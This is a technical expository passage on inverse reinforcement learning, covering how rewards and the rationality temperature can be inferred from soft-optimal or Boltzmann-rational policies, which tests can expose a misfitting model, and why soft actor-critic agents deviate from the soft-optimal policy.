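Suppose the policy is soft-optimal. Taking the logarithm of its formula gives α ln π(a|s) = Qsoft(s, a) − Vsoft(s). Since Qsoft(s, a) is the immediate reward plus γ E[Vsoft(s′)], rearranging gives

r(s, a) = α ln π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)],

where V is the soft value function and r(s, a) is the reward averaged over next states.

The policy alone does not determine V. Cao and colleagues prove that any function V will do: each choice gives a different reward, and the policy is soft-optimal for all of them. To see why, put the formula for r into the soft Bellman equation. The terms in E[V(s′)] cancel, which leaves

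α ln Σ exp( ln π(a|s) + V(s)/α ) = V(s) + α ln Σ π(a|s) = V(s),

because the probabilities sum to one. So V solves the soft Bellman equation for this reward, and since that equation has only one solution, V is the soft value function. Substituting it back into the softmax returns π.

With 100 states and 4 actions, the reward has 400 values. The policy gives three independent log-odds in each state, or 300 numbers, and the other 100 are the values of V, which can be chosen freely. The formula also works for fixed-length episodes. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states it for policies and rewards that change over time, with a separate V for each step.

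The terms V(s) − γ E[V(s′)] amount to potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where Φ is a function of the state (here, −V). Shaping adds reward when the agent enters a state with high Φ and subtracts the same amount when it leaves, so over a whole episode it shifts the value of every policy equally.

This ambiguity is harmless for some purposes. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) shows that you can set V to zero and use ln π as the reward. If the agent is soft-optimal, this reward gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, in units of α. The method stops working if the discount factor or the environment's dynamics change.

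Some methods pick one reward by convention, for example by giving a reference action zero reward in every state. Belomestny and colleagues choose the reward whose square, averaged over the agent's own behaviour, is smallest. Such a convention makes the reward unique, but the policy provides no evidence for the convention.

### Using more than one agent

Evidence can come from a second agent trained on the same reward with a different discount factor or in a different environment. Each agent has its own value function, but the inversion formula must give the same reward for both:

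α ln π₁(a|s) + V₁(s) − γ₁ E₁[V₁(s′)] = α ln π₂(a|s) + V₂(s) − γ₂ E₂[V₂(s′)].

With 100 states and 4 actions, these are 400 linear equations in 200 unknown values. Adding a constant to the reward changes neither policy, so at most 199 of the unknowns can be determined. Cao and colleagues prove that if the two problems differ enough, at most one reward fits both agents, up to an added constant.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) defines "differ enough" as a condition that a computer can check. The matrix of coefficients must have rank 2n − 1 for n states, or 199 for 100 states. The paper also extends the condition to three or more agents. If only the discount factor changes, the condition depends on how differently the actions move the agent, not on the two discount factors. But discount factors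 that are close together make the equations nearly redundant, so small errors in the probabilities or the dynamics can produce large errors in the reward.

Cao and colleagues tried this in a random environment with 10 states and 5 actions. Given a single policy, trained at γ = 0.95, their optimiser matched the action probabilities to within about one part in ten thousand but returned the wrong reward from all six random starting points. After they added the optimal policy for γ = 0.25, the optimiser recovered the reward up to a constant, with errors about ten times smaller.

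Rolland and colleagues used a grid with 100 states and 4 actions, in which the agent sometimes slips to a random neighbouring cell. Two agents with slip rates of 0.2 and 0.4 were enough to identify the reward, and so were two agents with the same slip rate but different discount factors.

Some rewards remain ambiguous no matter how many agents one adds. If part of the state evolves independently of everything else, no policy can affect a reward that depends only on that part, so one cannot infer the reward from behaviour. Rolland and colleagues tested a second grid where the wind evolves this way. Four agents with different wind patterns were still enough to predict optimal behaviour under new wind patterns.

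The second agent has to be trained on the second problem, because a frozen network keeps applying its old policy when someone changes the physics or the discount factor. Treating that policy as optimal for the new problem would give a false reward. The method therefore suits researchers who can rerun the training.

A fixed deadline can sometimes replace the second agent. Cao and colleagues show that if the episode length and final reward are known, and the same reward function applies at every earlier step, then observing how the policy changes as the deadline approaches can identify the reward up to a constant. In a deterministic environment where the agent can stay in its starting state and reach any other state within d steps, d + 1 steps are enough. The policy network must receive the time as an input, and many networks do not.

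### Why an unrestricted fit is empty

The inversion formula works for any policy that gives every action nonzero probability, including a network with random weights, because its derivation doesn't assume that the policy was trained.

The simplest case is the reward α ln π(a|s), with V = 0. The rearrangement that gave the soft-optimal policy earlier shows that, in each state, any policy π′ has an expected reward plus α times its entropy equal to −α times its KL divergence from π. This is zero if π′ matches π and negative otherwise, so π is optimal for this reward, which is higher for actions that π is more likely to take.

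A model can therefore fit perfectly with a badly wrong reward. In the example with actions A and B, the Boltzmann-rational agent chooses B with probability 0.27 at α = 0.1. A soft-optimal model reproduces all of the agent's probabilities if the reward for the actions that follow B is 0.44 instead of 0.9. The difference of 0.46 is the entropy bonus for choosing freely among 100 actions, which the real agent does not value.

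Boltzmann rationality is just as flexible as the maximum-entropy model. For any policy with full support, set Q(s, a) = α ln π(a|s) and define the reward as Q(s, a) − γ E[max Q(s′, a′)]. Q then satisfies the ordinary Bellman equation, so it is the Q* of that reward, and its softmax is π. Kalweit and colleagues compute rewards for this model in closed form and match the action probabilities exactly. If the reward is unrestricted, the two softmax models therefore always fit equally well.

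Unrestricted fits with neural networks have the same problem. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that maximum entropy IRL over rewards of the form α ln p is equivalent to behavioural cloning, which trains a network p to copy the agent's choices. An unrestricted fit rules out only policies that give some action a probability of exactly zero. A flexible reward model may also predict choices well in new states from the same episodes, because a cloned policy would generalise there too. Such predictions support the likelihood only if they are more accurate than those of behavioural cloning.

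### Tests that can fail

A test needs more log-odds than there are free values to fit them. The counts below assume 100 states, 4 actions, and dynamics that make the equations as informative as possible. Rewards that predict the same behaviour for every agent listed in a row count as one.

| What the tester has or assumes | Log-odds | Free values | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, any reward | 300 | 300 | 0 |
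| One agent, reward depends only on the state | 300 | 99 | 201 |
| Two agents with different discount factors, any reward | 600 | 399 | 201 |
| Two agents with different temperatures, any reward | 600 | 300 | 300 |
| One agent, known reward and temperature | 300 | 0 | 300 |

If the tester trained the agent or can read the reward from the code, they don't have to infer the reward. They can compute Q*, the soft Q-function and Q^π, then check which gives the right log-odds. In a small environment, repeatedly applying the Bellman equations gives all three. In a large simulator, Q^π is the easiest to estimate. The tester restores a saved state, forces an action, lets the agent continue, and averages the discounted reward over many runs. Q* is harder because it requires an optimal policy, and errors in the estimate can look like misfit. If the temperature is unknown, the tester also has to fit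 β, which adds only one free parameter.

A tester who doesn't know the reward can retrain the agent at a different temperature α. Van der Laan and colleagues show that all the rewards compatible with a soft-optimal policy predict the same behaviour when the temperature changes or some actions are removed, as long as the dynamics and discount factor stay the same. The tester can therefore use the first agent's α ln π as the reward, solve for the soft-optimal policy at the new temperature, and compare it with the second agent.

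The Boltzmann-rational agent above fails this test. The soft-optimal model fit it perfectly at α = 0.1, with a later reward of 0.44. At α = 0.05, the same fit predicts that the agent will choose B 0.14% of the time, but the agent chooses it 12% of the time.

**A reward that depends only on the state.** Many tasks reward the agent for where it is and not for what it does there. If r(s) is the same for every action, subtracting the inversion formula for action b from the one for action a removes both r(s) and V(s):

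α ln[ π(a|s) / π(b|s) ] = γ ( E[V(s′) | s, a] − E[V(s′) | s, b] ).

With 4 actions, each state gives three such equations, so 100 states give 300. If the dynamics and discount factor are known, the only unknowns are the 100 values of V. Adding the same constant to all of them leaves the equations unchanged, so there are effectively 99 unknowns. Cao and colleagues prove that these equations have a solution exactly when the policy is soft-optimal for some state-only reward. The temperature and discount factor only rescale V, so an error in either would distort the recovered reward without changing whether a solution exists.

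No trained network will satisfy 300 equations exactly. Cao and colleagues suggest the least-squares solution, whose remaining error measures the misfit. With 99 free values, the fit would account for about a third of the variation even in random log-odds, so the baseline is above zero. Shuffling the action probabilities within each state and fitting again gives a baseline for the actual environment.

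An ε-greedy agent's policy can fail, for example. Suppose "right" is its best action throughout a region of a grid with deterministic moves. The agent takes "up", "down" and "left" equally often, so the cells above, below and to the left of any cell must have the same V, and the cell to the right must have a higher one. V is then constant along one diagonal because the cells above and to the left have equal values, and along the other because the cells below and to the left do. One step along each diagonal leads from the cell on the left to the cell on the right, so these two cells must also have equal values, which contradicts the higher value on the right.

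Passing the test does not distinguish the softmax models from each other. If the reward depends only on the state, Q* is r(s) plus the discounted expected value of the next state, so a Boltzmann-rational policy satisfies the same equations, with V* in place of Vsoft. The same is true of a softmax of Q^π. A tester who assumed soft optimality would fit the Boltzmann-rational agent perfectly but infer a reward that is too low in each state by the difference between the smoothed and the ordinary maximum of Q*. With 4 actions this error is at most α ln 4, or 0.14 at α = 0.1, apart from the usual constant. That may be tolerable if rewards are around 1. Distinguishing the models requires a known reward or a second agent.

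A failed test is also ambiguous, because the reward may depend on the action after all. If each action has its own fixed energy penalty, the tester can add three relative penalties to the unknowns and still have 198 surplus equations. Rolland and colleagues give a rank condition for rewards built from any set of known features. In their investment model with 400 states, two agents were not enough to identify an unrestricted reward, but they were enough to identify exactly a reward restricted to three features.

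The count of 99 also assumes that different states lead to some of the same next states. If every action leads to a state that can't be reached any other way, each set of three equations introduces four new values of V, and a solution always exists. This happens in text generation, where each token creates a new context, so a state-only restriction rules nothing out for a language model. In other environments, the tester should query states that share some next states.

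The test is especially simple for the linear-quadratic problem with continuous actions. Suppose that taking action a in state s leads to the next state μ_s s + μ_a a, plus a constant and noise of fixed size. Cao and colleagues show that a Gaussian policy is consistent with a state-only reward only if its mean action has slope −μ_s/μ_a in s. The agent then cancels the effect of the current state and aims for the same next state from everywhere, which makes sense if only the state it reaches matters.

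**Held-out states and new environments.** A restricted reward also predicts behaviour beyond the data used to fit it. In the grid, one could fit the 99 values to 80 states and predict the 60 log-odds in the other 20, provided the 80 states determine the values needed for those predictions. One could then compare the predictions with those from behavioural cloning on the same 80 states.

Predicting the behaviour of an agent trained in a new environment is a harder test, and a failed prediction may only mean that the earlier agents' data left the reward ambiguous. Rolland and colleagues give a rank condition that holds if and only if every reward compatible with the earlier agents yields the same optimal policy in the new environment. In the investment model, it held for a third environment with much larger productivity shocks, even though data from the two earlier agents wasn't enough to identify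 the reward. When the condition holds and the new agent has trained to convergence, a wrong prediction is evidence against the likelihood.

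## Estimating the temperature and measuring what it leaves unexplained

Comparing a softmax model with a policy's log-odds requires a value for β, which behaviour alone doesn't determine, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves the policy unchanged. For a Boltzmann-rational agent, this is because Q* doubles with the reward, so β Q* stays the same. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proves it for soft-optimal agents by working backwards from the last step of the episode. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) gives the intuition that a highly rational player in a low-stakes game behaves exactly like an erratic player in a high-stakes game.

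### Fixing the scale of the reward

The easiest way to estimate β is to use a reward that the tester already knows. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, ask a person to pursue a known calibration reward, choose the β that best explains the person's behaviour, and then use that β to infer other rewards. They concede that it can be hard to get a person to adopt a given reward. With a network it is easy, since the training reward can serve as the known reward if the tester can read it from the code. A tester who knows only the training recipe can train a second agent on a known reward and use that agent's β for the first. This works if the recipe sets β, as entropy-regularised training does through α. For other agents, the second agent's β is a guess, which the tester can check by fitting β on several known rewards and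 seeing whether the values agree.

If the reward is unknown, the tester can fix its scale by convention. Virk and colleagues do this for two-player zero-sum games in which the payoff is a weighted sum of known features. They assume a value for the norm of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) and prove that equilibrium play then determines both the weights and the temperature, provided that the features have distinguishable effects on the players' choices and the players don't choose uniformly at random. The second condition is needed because uniform play is consistent with a reward of zero at any temperature. If the assumed norm is wrong by some factor, the estimated temperature is wrong by the same factor, but the weights keep their relative sizes. In simulations with assumed norms from a tenth to ten times the true value, the error in the direction of the weights stayed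 low.

Fixing the norm of the rewards doesn't determine β uniquely when adding a constant to every reward leaves behaviour unchanged. In a single choice between two actions, rewards of 1 and 0 produce the same policy as rewards of 2 and 1, but their norms are 1 and 2.24. Rescaling both pairs to norm 1 would give values of β that differ by a factor of 2.24 for the same agent. *TRAIL-IRL* (Zhu, Fang and Zheng, 2026) therefore centres rewards as well as normalising them.

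The third option is to put a joint prior on the reward and β and infer both. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) lists joint estimation and a fixed β as the standard choices. Joint estimation doesn't remove the ambiguity, since every pair with the same product of β and reward has the same likelihood. The data determine only the product, so a prior that favours rewards twice as large will roughly halve the estimate of β.

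### Minimising the KL divergence

Once the reward is known, the rest is a search over a single number. Ghosal and colleagues use the β whose soft-optimal policy has the smallest KL divergence from the agent's policy, and with access to the action probabilities they compute it exactly, without sampling:

1. For a candidate β, compute the soft Q-function backwards from the end of the episode. Its softmax is the model policy π_β.
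2. For every state and action, compute the difference d(s, a) = ln π(a|s) − ln π_β(a|s).
3. Treat d as a reward, and compute the total that the agent's own policy π would collect over an episode. This total is the KL divergence between the two policies' distributions over whole trajectories. The environment's transition probabilities don't appear in it, because both policies face the same ones and they cancel.
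4. Repeat for other values of β and keep the one with the smallest total.

In a large simulator, the tester can instead run the agent and average the sum of d over its episodes. The divergence weights each state by how often the agent reaches it, so the fit depends mostly on the states it visits most often.

In step 1, the soft value function has to give entropy a weight of 1/β, as in the recursion that MacDermott and colleagues use, for π_β to maximise reward plus entropy. The version in Ghosal and colleagues' main text uses a weight of 1 whatever β is. With that constant weight, doubling the reward and halving β would change the policy instead of leaving it the same.

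The other two softmax models take less computation to fit. Q* and Q^π don't depend on the candidate β, so the tester computes them once and then fits a logistic regression with one coefficient and no intercept.

### A gradient made of rewards

MacDermott and colleagues find the same β by a different route. They maximise the expected log probability that the model gives to the agent's actions. This differs from the negative KL divergence only by the agent's own entropy, which β doesn't affect. The gradient turns out to be very simple:

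(agent's expected total reward) − (model's expected total reward).

The derivative of ln π_β(a|s) with respect to β is the action's advantage under the model's policy, calculated from reward without entropy. If the agent's action is better than the model's average choice, its log probability rises as β increases. Adding these advantages along the agent's trajectories gives the difference in total reward between the agent's policy and the model's.

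The algorithm starts from some β, computes the soft-optimal policy, and raises β if the agent's expected reward is higher than that policy's. The objective is concave in β, so any local maximum is also global. If the agent is optimal, β grows without limit, and if it does worse than random, β is negative. With discounting, the gradient uses discounted sums of rewards, so the log probabilities need the same weights. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) defines a discounted likelihood for this purpose, which gives later steps less weight in the fit.

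MacDermott and colleagues illustrate the method with a mouse that sees cheese to its left or right and moves towards it with probability 0.8. Reaching the cheese gives a reward of +1 and missing it gives −1, so the action gap is 2 and the mouse's expected reward is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. At β = 0 the model chooses at random and its expected reward is 0, so β must rise until the two expected rewards match, at β = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The model's log-odds of moving towards the cheese are then 2 ln 2 = ln 4, which matches the mouse's odds of 4 to 1.

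They then compute a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, which is the model's expected log probability minus that of a uniformly random guess. For the mouse this is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always reached the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. Refitting β makes the score independent of the reward's scale. With β held at 1, doubling the value of the cheese would change the expected log probability for the perfect mouse from −0.13 to −0.018, although its behaviour would be the same.

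### Predictive gain and fit

The score measures how much better the model predicts the agent than chance does, so a policy can score well and still have the wrong form. For n actions and a single decision,

score = ln n − (entropy of the agent's choice) − (leftover KL divergence).

The mouse's leftover KL is necessarily zero, because β can match any single log-odds exactly. A choice among more actions is a better test of the fit. Suppose four actions have rewards of 1, 0.9, 0.5 and 0, and the agent takes the best one 92.5% of the time and each of the others 2.5% of the time. The best-fitting β is about 7.5.

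| Reward of action | Agent | Fitted model | Agent's log-odds, best action against this one | β from this pair alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 92.5% | 67% | | |
| 0.9 | 2.5% | 32% | 3.6 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 1.6% | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| 0 | 2.5% | 0.04% | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The agent scores 0.68, more than three times the mouse's score, although the model's estimates of the agent's probabilities are all badly wrong. An exactly Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 7.5 would have the same score and no remaining KL divergence.

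At the best β, the agent and the model earn the same average reward, 0.96 in this case. The soft Bellman equation also implies that the model's expected log probability equals β times the agent's expected reward, minus a term that depends only on β and the starting state. For a known reward and a fixed number of decisions, the fitted β and the score therefore depend only on the agent's average reward, and neither contains information about which mistakes led to that average.

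The score also depends on the task. MacDermott and colleagues computed it for optimal policies in a windy gridworld with a cliff. As the goal region grew from one square to three, the score fell from 37.8 to 16.8, and at four squares it was 18.9. Every policy was optimal for its reward, but an easier goal leaves more ways to do well and so less evidence that the agent is pursuing it. (They also ran the measure on ε-greedy agents, whose scores mostly fell as ε rose.)

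The same paper extends the algorithm to an unknown reward by training a reward network along with β. The gradient for the network's parameters has the same form as the gradient for β, with the derivative of the reward in place of the reward. The fitted β then means little, because the network can rescale the reward to offset any change in β. If the reward may depend on the agent's actions, the score also has the same problem as the unrestricted fit, because every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, as MacDermott and colleagues point out.

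### Checks to run after fitting

The leftover KL is the natural first check, and computing it requires the agent's action probabilities. From sampled actions alone, we can estimate the model's log-likelihood but cannot directly determine how much of the shortfall comes from the agent's own randomness. In the four-action example, the leftover is 0.35 nats per decision. The model captures 66% of the agent's predictable behaviour, calculated as the score divided by the sum of the score and the leftover. Over 100 such decisions, the leftover adds up to 35 nats, so a typical sequence of the agent's actions is about e^35 times less probable under the model than under the agent's real policy. The leftover is worth computing for each candidate likelihood on the same states.

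The second check is a plot, because an average can hide errors on rare actions. For each pair of actions in a state, the plot shows the difference in Q-values on the horizontal axis and the log-odds on the vertical axis. If the model is right, the points lie on a straight line through the origin with slope β. The four-action agent gives a flat line at log-odds of 3.6. A curve that rises steeply and then levels off suggests ordinary policy gradient, where log-odds grow roughly with the logarithm of the Q-value difference. Repeating the plot with Q*, the soft Q-function and Q^π shows which gives the straightest line.

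Errors in the Q-values scatter the points on this plot horizontally, which makes the fitted slope too shallow. If the errors in the gaps have the same variance as the true gaps, the fitted slope is about half the true β. A tester who estimates Q^π from rollouts can repeat the rollouts to measure the error and correct for it.

The third check is to fit β separately in each state. Given the right Q-function, all three softmax models imply the same β in every state, so the spread of the fitted values measures the misfit. Plotting these values against other properties of the state can show the source of the misfit. If β rises with the number of visits during training, that would suggest the ordinary gradient is the cause, because it learns slowly in rarely visited states. States where the gaps between Q-values are all tiny give very noisy estimates and should get little weight.

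Raw accuracy is a poor substitute for a fitted β. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) measured how far a language-model agent's choices in grid mazes diverged from the optimal policy. The divergence grew with grid size and obstacle density, and it varied more when the agent was far from the goal. The agent's β may fall in harder mazes, but an agent with a constant β also makes more mistakes where the gaps in value between actions are smaller, and with discounting these gaps shrink as the goal recedes. Only a β fitted to the gaps in each state can separate the two explanations.

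Fitting one β to several agents causes a related error. Zhu and colleagues model a set of trajectories as a mixture in which each trajectory has one of several rewards and one of several temperatures. They prove that, under their conditions, a mixture with a single shared temperature can't reproduce such data, even if it has a separate reward for every combination of reward and temperature in the original. A shared-temperature model may therefore treat differences in noise as differences in preference. In 140 autumn migrations by 79 white storks, a model with four rewards and three temperatures scored better than the shared-temperature models on a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters. Pooling checkpoints or random seeds of one agent carries the same risk, since the amount of training can change β while the reward stays the same.

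A low β can also mean that the tester has the wrong reward. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) uses this idea to interpret people's corrections to a robot. If a person could have achieved the same effect on the robot's known features with less effort, the estimated β is low, and the robot takes this as a sign that the correction concerned something outside its set of possible rewards. A trained agent that competently pursues a goal other than its training reward would also appear noisy when fitted to that reward. The plot of log-odds helps distinguish such an agent from a noisy one, because it would show the agent confidently preferring actions with lower Q-values.

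If the training code contains a temperature α, the last check is to compare the fitted β with 1/α, in the reward units that the algorithm received. This can catch a misfit that the other checks miss. In the earlier example, action A gave a reward of 1 and action B led to 100 actions worth 0.9 each. A Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 10 chooses B 27% of the time. A soft-optimal model with the correct reward fits this agent with no leftover KL, but only at β = 56, because the problem has just one nontrivial log-odds and β is free to match it. If the code has α = 0.1, the mismatch between 56 and 10 reveals that the model is wrong. The mismatch could also come from incomplete training, a reward that the code rescales, or a lower sampling temperature in deployment, so the tester has to rule these out first. For an agent trained without an entropy term, the tester can instead check whether β grows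 from earlier to later checkpoints.

### What an error in β costs

Ghosal and colleagues measured how much a wrong β worsens reward inference, using simulated people in a 10-by-10 grid with coloured tiles. Each reward consisted of four numbers, one per colour, with a norm of 1, and they ran the inference over a grid of 1,000 such rewards. They fitted β using five pieces of feedback on each of four calibration rewards, then inferred an unknown reward from five more pieces. They scored each inferred reward by regret, where 0 means optimising it earns as much as optimising the true reward, and 1 means it earns no more than acting at random.

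For demonstrations, comparisons between trajectories, and decisions about when to stop the robot, the fitted β did about as well as the true β, and its mean error was 0.05 to 0.06. A default β of 1 did much worse when the simulated person was very noisy, because 1 was then an overestimate. When 1 was an underestimate, using it hardly increased regret.

They explain the asymmetry with a short proof. Suppose the agent takes an action worth 0.5 less than the best one. Under the true reward, the model gives that action a probability of at most exp(−0.5β), which is 0.61 at β = 1 and 0.007 at β = 10. Each mistake therefore counts exponentially more against the true reward as the assumed β rises, and the inference favors rewards under which the mistakes look like good choices. A low β leaves the probability spread over many rewards. In another test with short-sighted demonstrators, lowering the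 default β from 1 to 0.5 brought its results closer to those of the fitted β, and raising it to 5 made them worse.

The paper also claims that if the agent is optimal, the true reward maximises the likelihood whatever β one assumes. The proof omits the softmax denominator, and the claim is false in general. If an agent always picks the better of two options whose rewards differ by 0.1, a reward with a gap of 1 makes its choices more probable than the true reward does at every positive β (73% against 52% at β = 1). Underestimating β thus exaggerates the gaps, though here it preserves the options' ranking. This may partly explain why underestimating β in the simulations increased the error in the reward values but not the regret. Ghosal and colleagues themselves attribute the difference to constant shifts in the reward.

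Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar asymmetry with a newer method, which learns a probability distribution over Q* and derives the reward from it. They picked four values of β that produced gridworld experts ranging from random to optimal, and ran the method on each expert with each of the four as the assumed value, using 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations and 30 random seeds. They measured how closely the learner matched the expert's probability of taking the best action. With little data, the method did best when it assumed a β below the true one. With more data, the error depended more on the mismatch in β, and slight underestimates still did better than overestimates. In their main experiments, they gave the method the same β that generated the demonstrations, so those results show how well it performs when β is already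 known. They leave inferring β along with the reward to future work.

In both studies β matters because the size of the reward is limited, by a norm of 1 in the first and by a prior over rewards in the second. If the scale were unrestricted, assuming a β twice the true value would only halve the inferred reward and leave the predicted behaviour unchanged. It is therefore safer to fix either β or the scale of the reward and let the data determine the other. Fixing both makes sense only if the tester has evidence for both, such as an α and a reward range from the training code. A tester who has to guess β should choose a low value.

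Fitting β can also compensate for some errors in the model's form. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who were Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 under distorted values. Some discounted the future too steeply, some attended mainly to the most intense rewards, and some overestimated or underestimated the chance of good outcomes. For demonstrations, fitting β reduced regret for the first two distortions but not the third. When they combined the first two, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β, and 0.05 with a perfect model of the distortions. The closest equivalent when testing a trained agent is assuming the wrong discount factor.

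They also computed the leftover KL for many candidate rewards, refitting β for each. Under strong optimism or pessimism, it was high for every reward, so no soft-optimal policy came close to the biased one. Under extreme short-sightedness (γ = 0.1), the leftover KL was near zero and the fitted β barely varied between rewards. The inferred reward was still worse than the one inferred with the true model, because all the candidate rewards fitted about equally well. A small leftover KL under the true reward is therefore not enough for inference. Other rewards must also fit noticeably worse, which a tester can check by repeating the fit with a sample of wrong rewards.

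There is little evidence from real people. Seven participants each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known rewards. The demonstration interface ran at six steps per second, and the agent kept sliding if the participant did nothing. For each reward, Ghosal and colleagues fitted β to data from the other four. The fitted β outperformed the default for demonstrations (p = 0.02) and when the algorithm could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001), but not for comparisons (p = 0.34), which participants answered almost perfectly. The 35 trials came from only seven people, so the p-values may overstate the certainty if the tests treated the trials as independent.

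## Soft Q-learning and soft actor-critic agents

Soft Q-learning and soft actor-critic (SAC) both maximise reward plus discounted entropy, so perfect training would produce exactly the soft-optimal policy. A maximum causal entropy likelihood should therefore fit these agents if it fits any trained agents. In practice, most of them fall short of the soft-optimal policy, and a shortfall of less than one nat can badly mislead an observer about what the agent values.

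### The two algorithms

Soft Q-learning trains a network, the critic, to satisfy the soft Bellman equation. For each recorded transition from s to s′ under action a with reward r, training moves Q(s, a) towards r + γ Vsoft(s′), where Vsoft is the smoothed maximum of the critic's Q-values. With discrete actions, the agent samples from the softmax of Q/α. Its policy matches the critic exactly, so any misfit comes from errors in the critic.

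With continuous actions the sum inside Vsoft becomes an integral, and sampling from exp(Q/α) is hard. Soft Q-learning then needs a second network that produces approximate samples. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, point out that its convergence depends on how well this sampler matches the target. They replaced the sampler with an actor whose probabilities are easy to compute, usually a normal distribution squashed by tanh. SAC repeats these steps:

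1. **Collect data.** The agent samples an action from the actor and stores the result in a replay buffer.
2. **Update the critics.** For each stored move, the program samples a new action a′ from the actor in state s′ and computes y = r + γ ( Q(s′, a′) − α ln π(a′|s′) ). SAC has two critics, each with a slowly updated copy, and the target uses the lower of the two copies' values. Both critics then move towards y.
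3. **Update the actor.** The program lowers the average of α ln π(a|s) − Q(s, a) over the actor's own actions. Apart from a constant, this is α times the KL divergence from the actor to exp(Q/α)/Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The step therefore projects exp(Q/α) onto the distributions that the actor can represent.
4. **Adjust the temperature.** Many versions also raise α when the actor's entropy is below a target and lower it when the entropy is above.

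Haarnoja and colleagues prove that, if the number of actions is finite, exact versions of steps 2 and 3 converge to the best policy the actor can represent. That policy may still be far from exp(Q/α).

### Errors in the critic

SAC's critic evaluates the current actor, so any failure of the projection also lowers the Q-values. If the actor's KL divergence from exp(Q/α) in some state is D nats, the critic's value for that state is αD lower than the soft Bellman equation would give. These losses add up over later steps. If one action leads to states where the divergence is always D and another leads to states where it is zero, the log-odds between the two actions are wrong by γD/(1 − γ), which is 69 for D = 0.69 and γ = 0.99. If the divergence is the same in every state, the losses cancel in the log-odds.

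Using the lower of two critics' estimates introduces a second error. Haarnoja and colleagues did this to counter overestimated values, and found that it sped up training. If the two critics have independent normal errors with standard deviation σ, the lower estimate is too low by 0.56σ on average. Unfamiliar actions are therefore undervalued more, because the critics' errors are larger for them. With σ = 0.1 for a familiar action, σ = 0.3 for an unfamiliar one and α = 0.1, the log-odds shift by 1.1, so the odds of the agent taking the unfamiliar action rather than the familiar one are about a third of what they should be. In practice the two critics learn from the same data, so their errors are correlated and the effect is smaller.

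Dividing by α magnifies these errors. An agent that earns a reward of about 10 per step has Q-values near 1,000 at γ = 0.99. If α = 0.1, a 0.1% error in the Q-value of only one of two actions changes their log-odds by about 10. So even a critic that trains an excellent agent can be useless for predicting how often that agent takes its second-best action.

### Two equal peaks

The shape of the actor's action distribution causes a different kind of misfit. Suppose an agent steers around an obstacle with a single action between −1 and 1, and swerving left or right works equally well. The target exp(Q/α) then has two equal peaks, at −0.5 and 0.5. Let each peak be a normal curve with standard deviation 0.05, and ignore the squashing.

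An actor that covers only the right-hand peak has twice the target's density there, so its KL divergence from the target is ln 2 = 0.69 nats. A wide normal distribution that covers both peaks has a far higher divergence, because it often produces swerves too small to avoid the obstacle.

| Actor | KL from actor to target (SAC minimises this) | KL from target to actor |
|---|---|---|
| One peak only | 0.69 | 99 |
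| Wide, covering both peaks | 18 | 1.6 |

*Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* (2021) treats both directions of the divergence as possible rules for updating an actor. SAC uses the direction in the first column, so its policy covers only one peak. Missing the other peak does not reduce the agent's reward, and at α = 0.1 it lowers the combined objective by only 0.07.

The observer's error is much larger. By the formula for normal policies, the actor's log-odds of 0.5 over −0.5 are 1/(2 × 0.05²) = 200. An observer who assumes a soft-optimal policy and α = 0.1 would conclude that swerving left is worth 20 less than swerving right, although the two are equally good. An observer who had only sampled actions would never see the agent swerve left and would draw much the same conclusion.

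The peaks need not be equal. If the actor matches a single peak that holds a share w of the target's probability, its KL divergence from the target is −ln w, which is 2.3 nats for a peak with a 10% share and 0.11 nats for one with 90%. Dong, Cheng and Zhang (2025) argue in *Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Diffusion Policy* that the projection tends to push a normal actor towards the region with the highest Q-value. But gradient steps move the actor only locally, so an actor that starts near the smaller peak may stay there. The observer would then rank the two actions in the wrong order.

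An easy check is to retrain the agent from several random seeds. If some agents swerve left and others right, with equal returns, the apparent dislike of one side comes from the shape of the actor's distribution.

### Actions at the torque limits

Squashing a normal distribution with tanh can give it two peaks. If the mean is 0 and the variance is above 1/2, tanh pushes enough probability outwards to create a peak near each limit. An actor can therefore cover two peaks at opposite ends of the range, though it also puts some probability in between.

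This matters because SAC agents often act near the limits. Sun, Devlin and colleagues (2021), in *Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)*, trained SAC agents for three million steps on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and found that their actions were mostly near the torque limits of 1.0 and −1.0. They mention this only as a likely reason why the agents were hard to imitate, and give no percentage. *Beyond Distributions* (2025) reports that 46.4% of a trained SAC policy's raw actions fell where the slope of tanh is below 0.05, which puts them beyond 97% of the limit in one direction or the other after squashing.

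The Boltzmann target can itself bunch actions at the limits. If Q rises by 2 per unit of torque and α = 0.1, exp(Q/α) puts 63% of its probability in the top 2.5% of the range. A squashed normal misfits the target's exact shape because its density falls to zero at the limit, where the target's is highest. *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (2026) explains this in terms of raw actions, before tanh is applied, where the target has heavier tails than a normal distribution. An observer who compares an action of 0.99 with one extremely close to 1 might therefore infer that the agent dislikes full torque, when the difference comes only from the density formula. In 32-bit arithmetic, tanh also rounds to exactly 1 for raw actions above about 9, and the log-density becomes infinite, so testers should record the raw actions.

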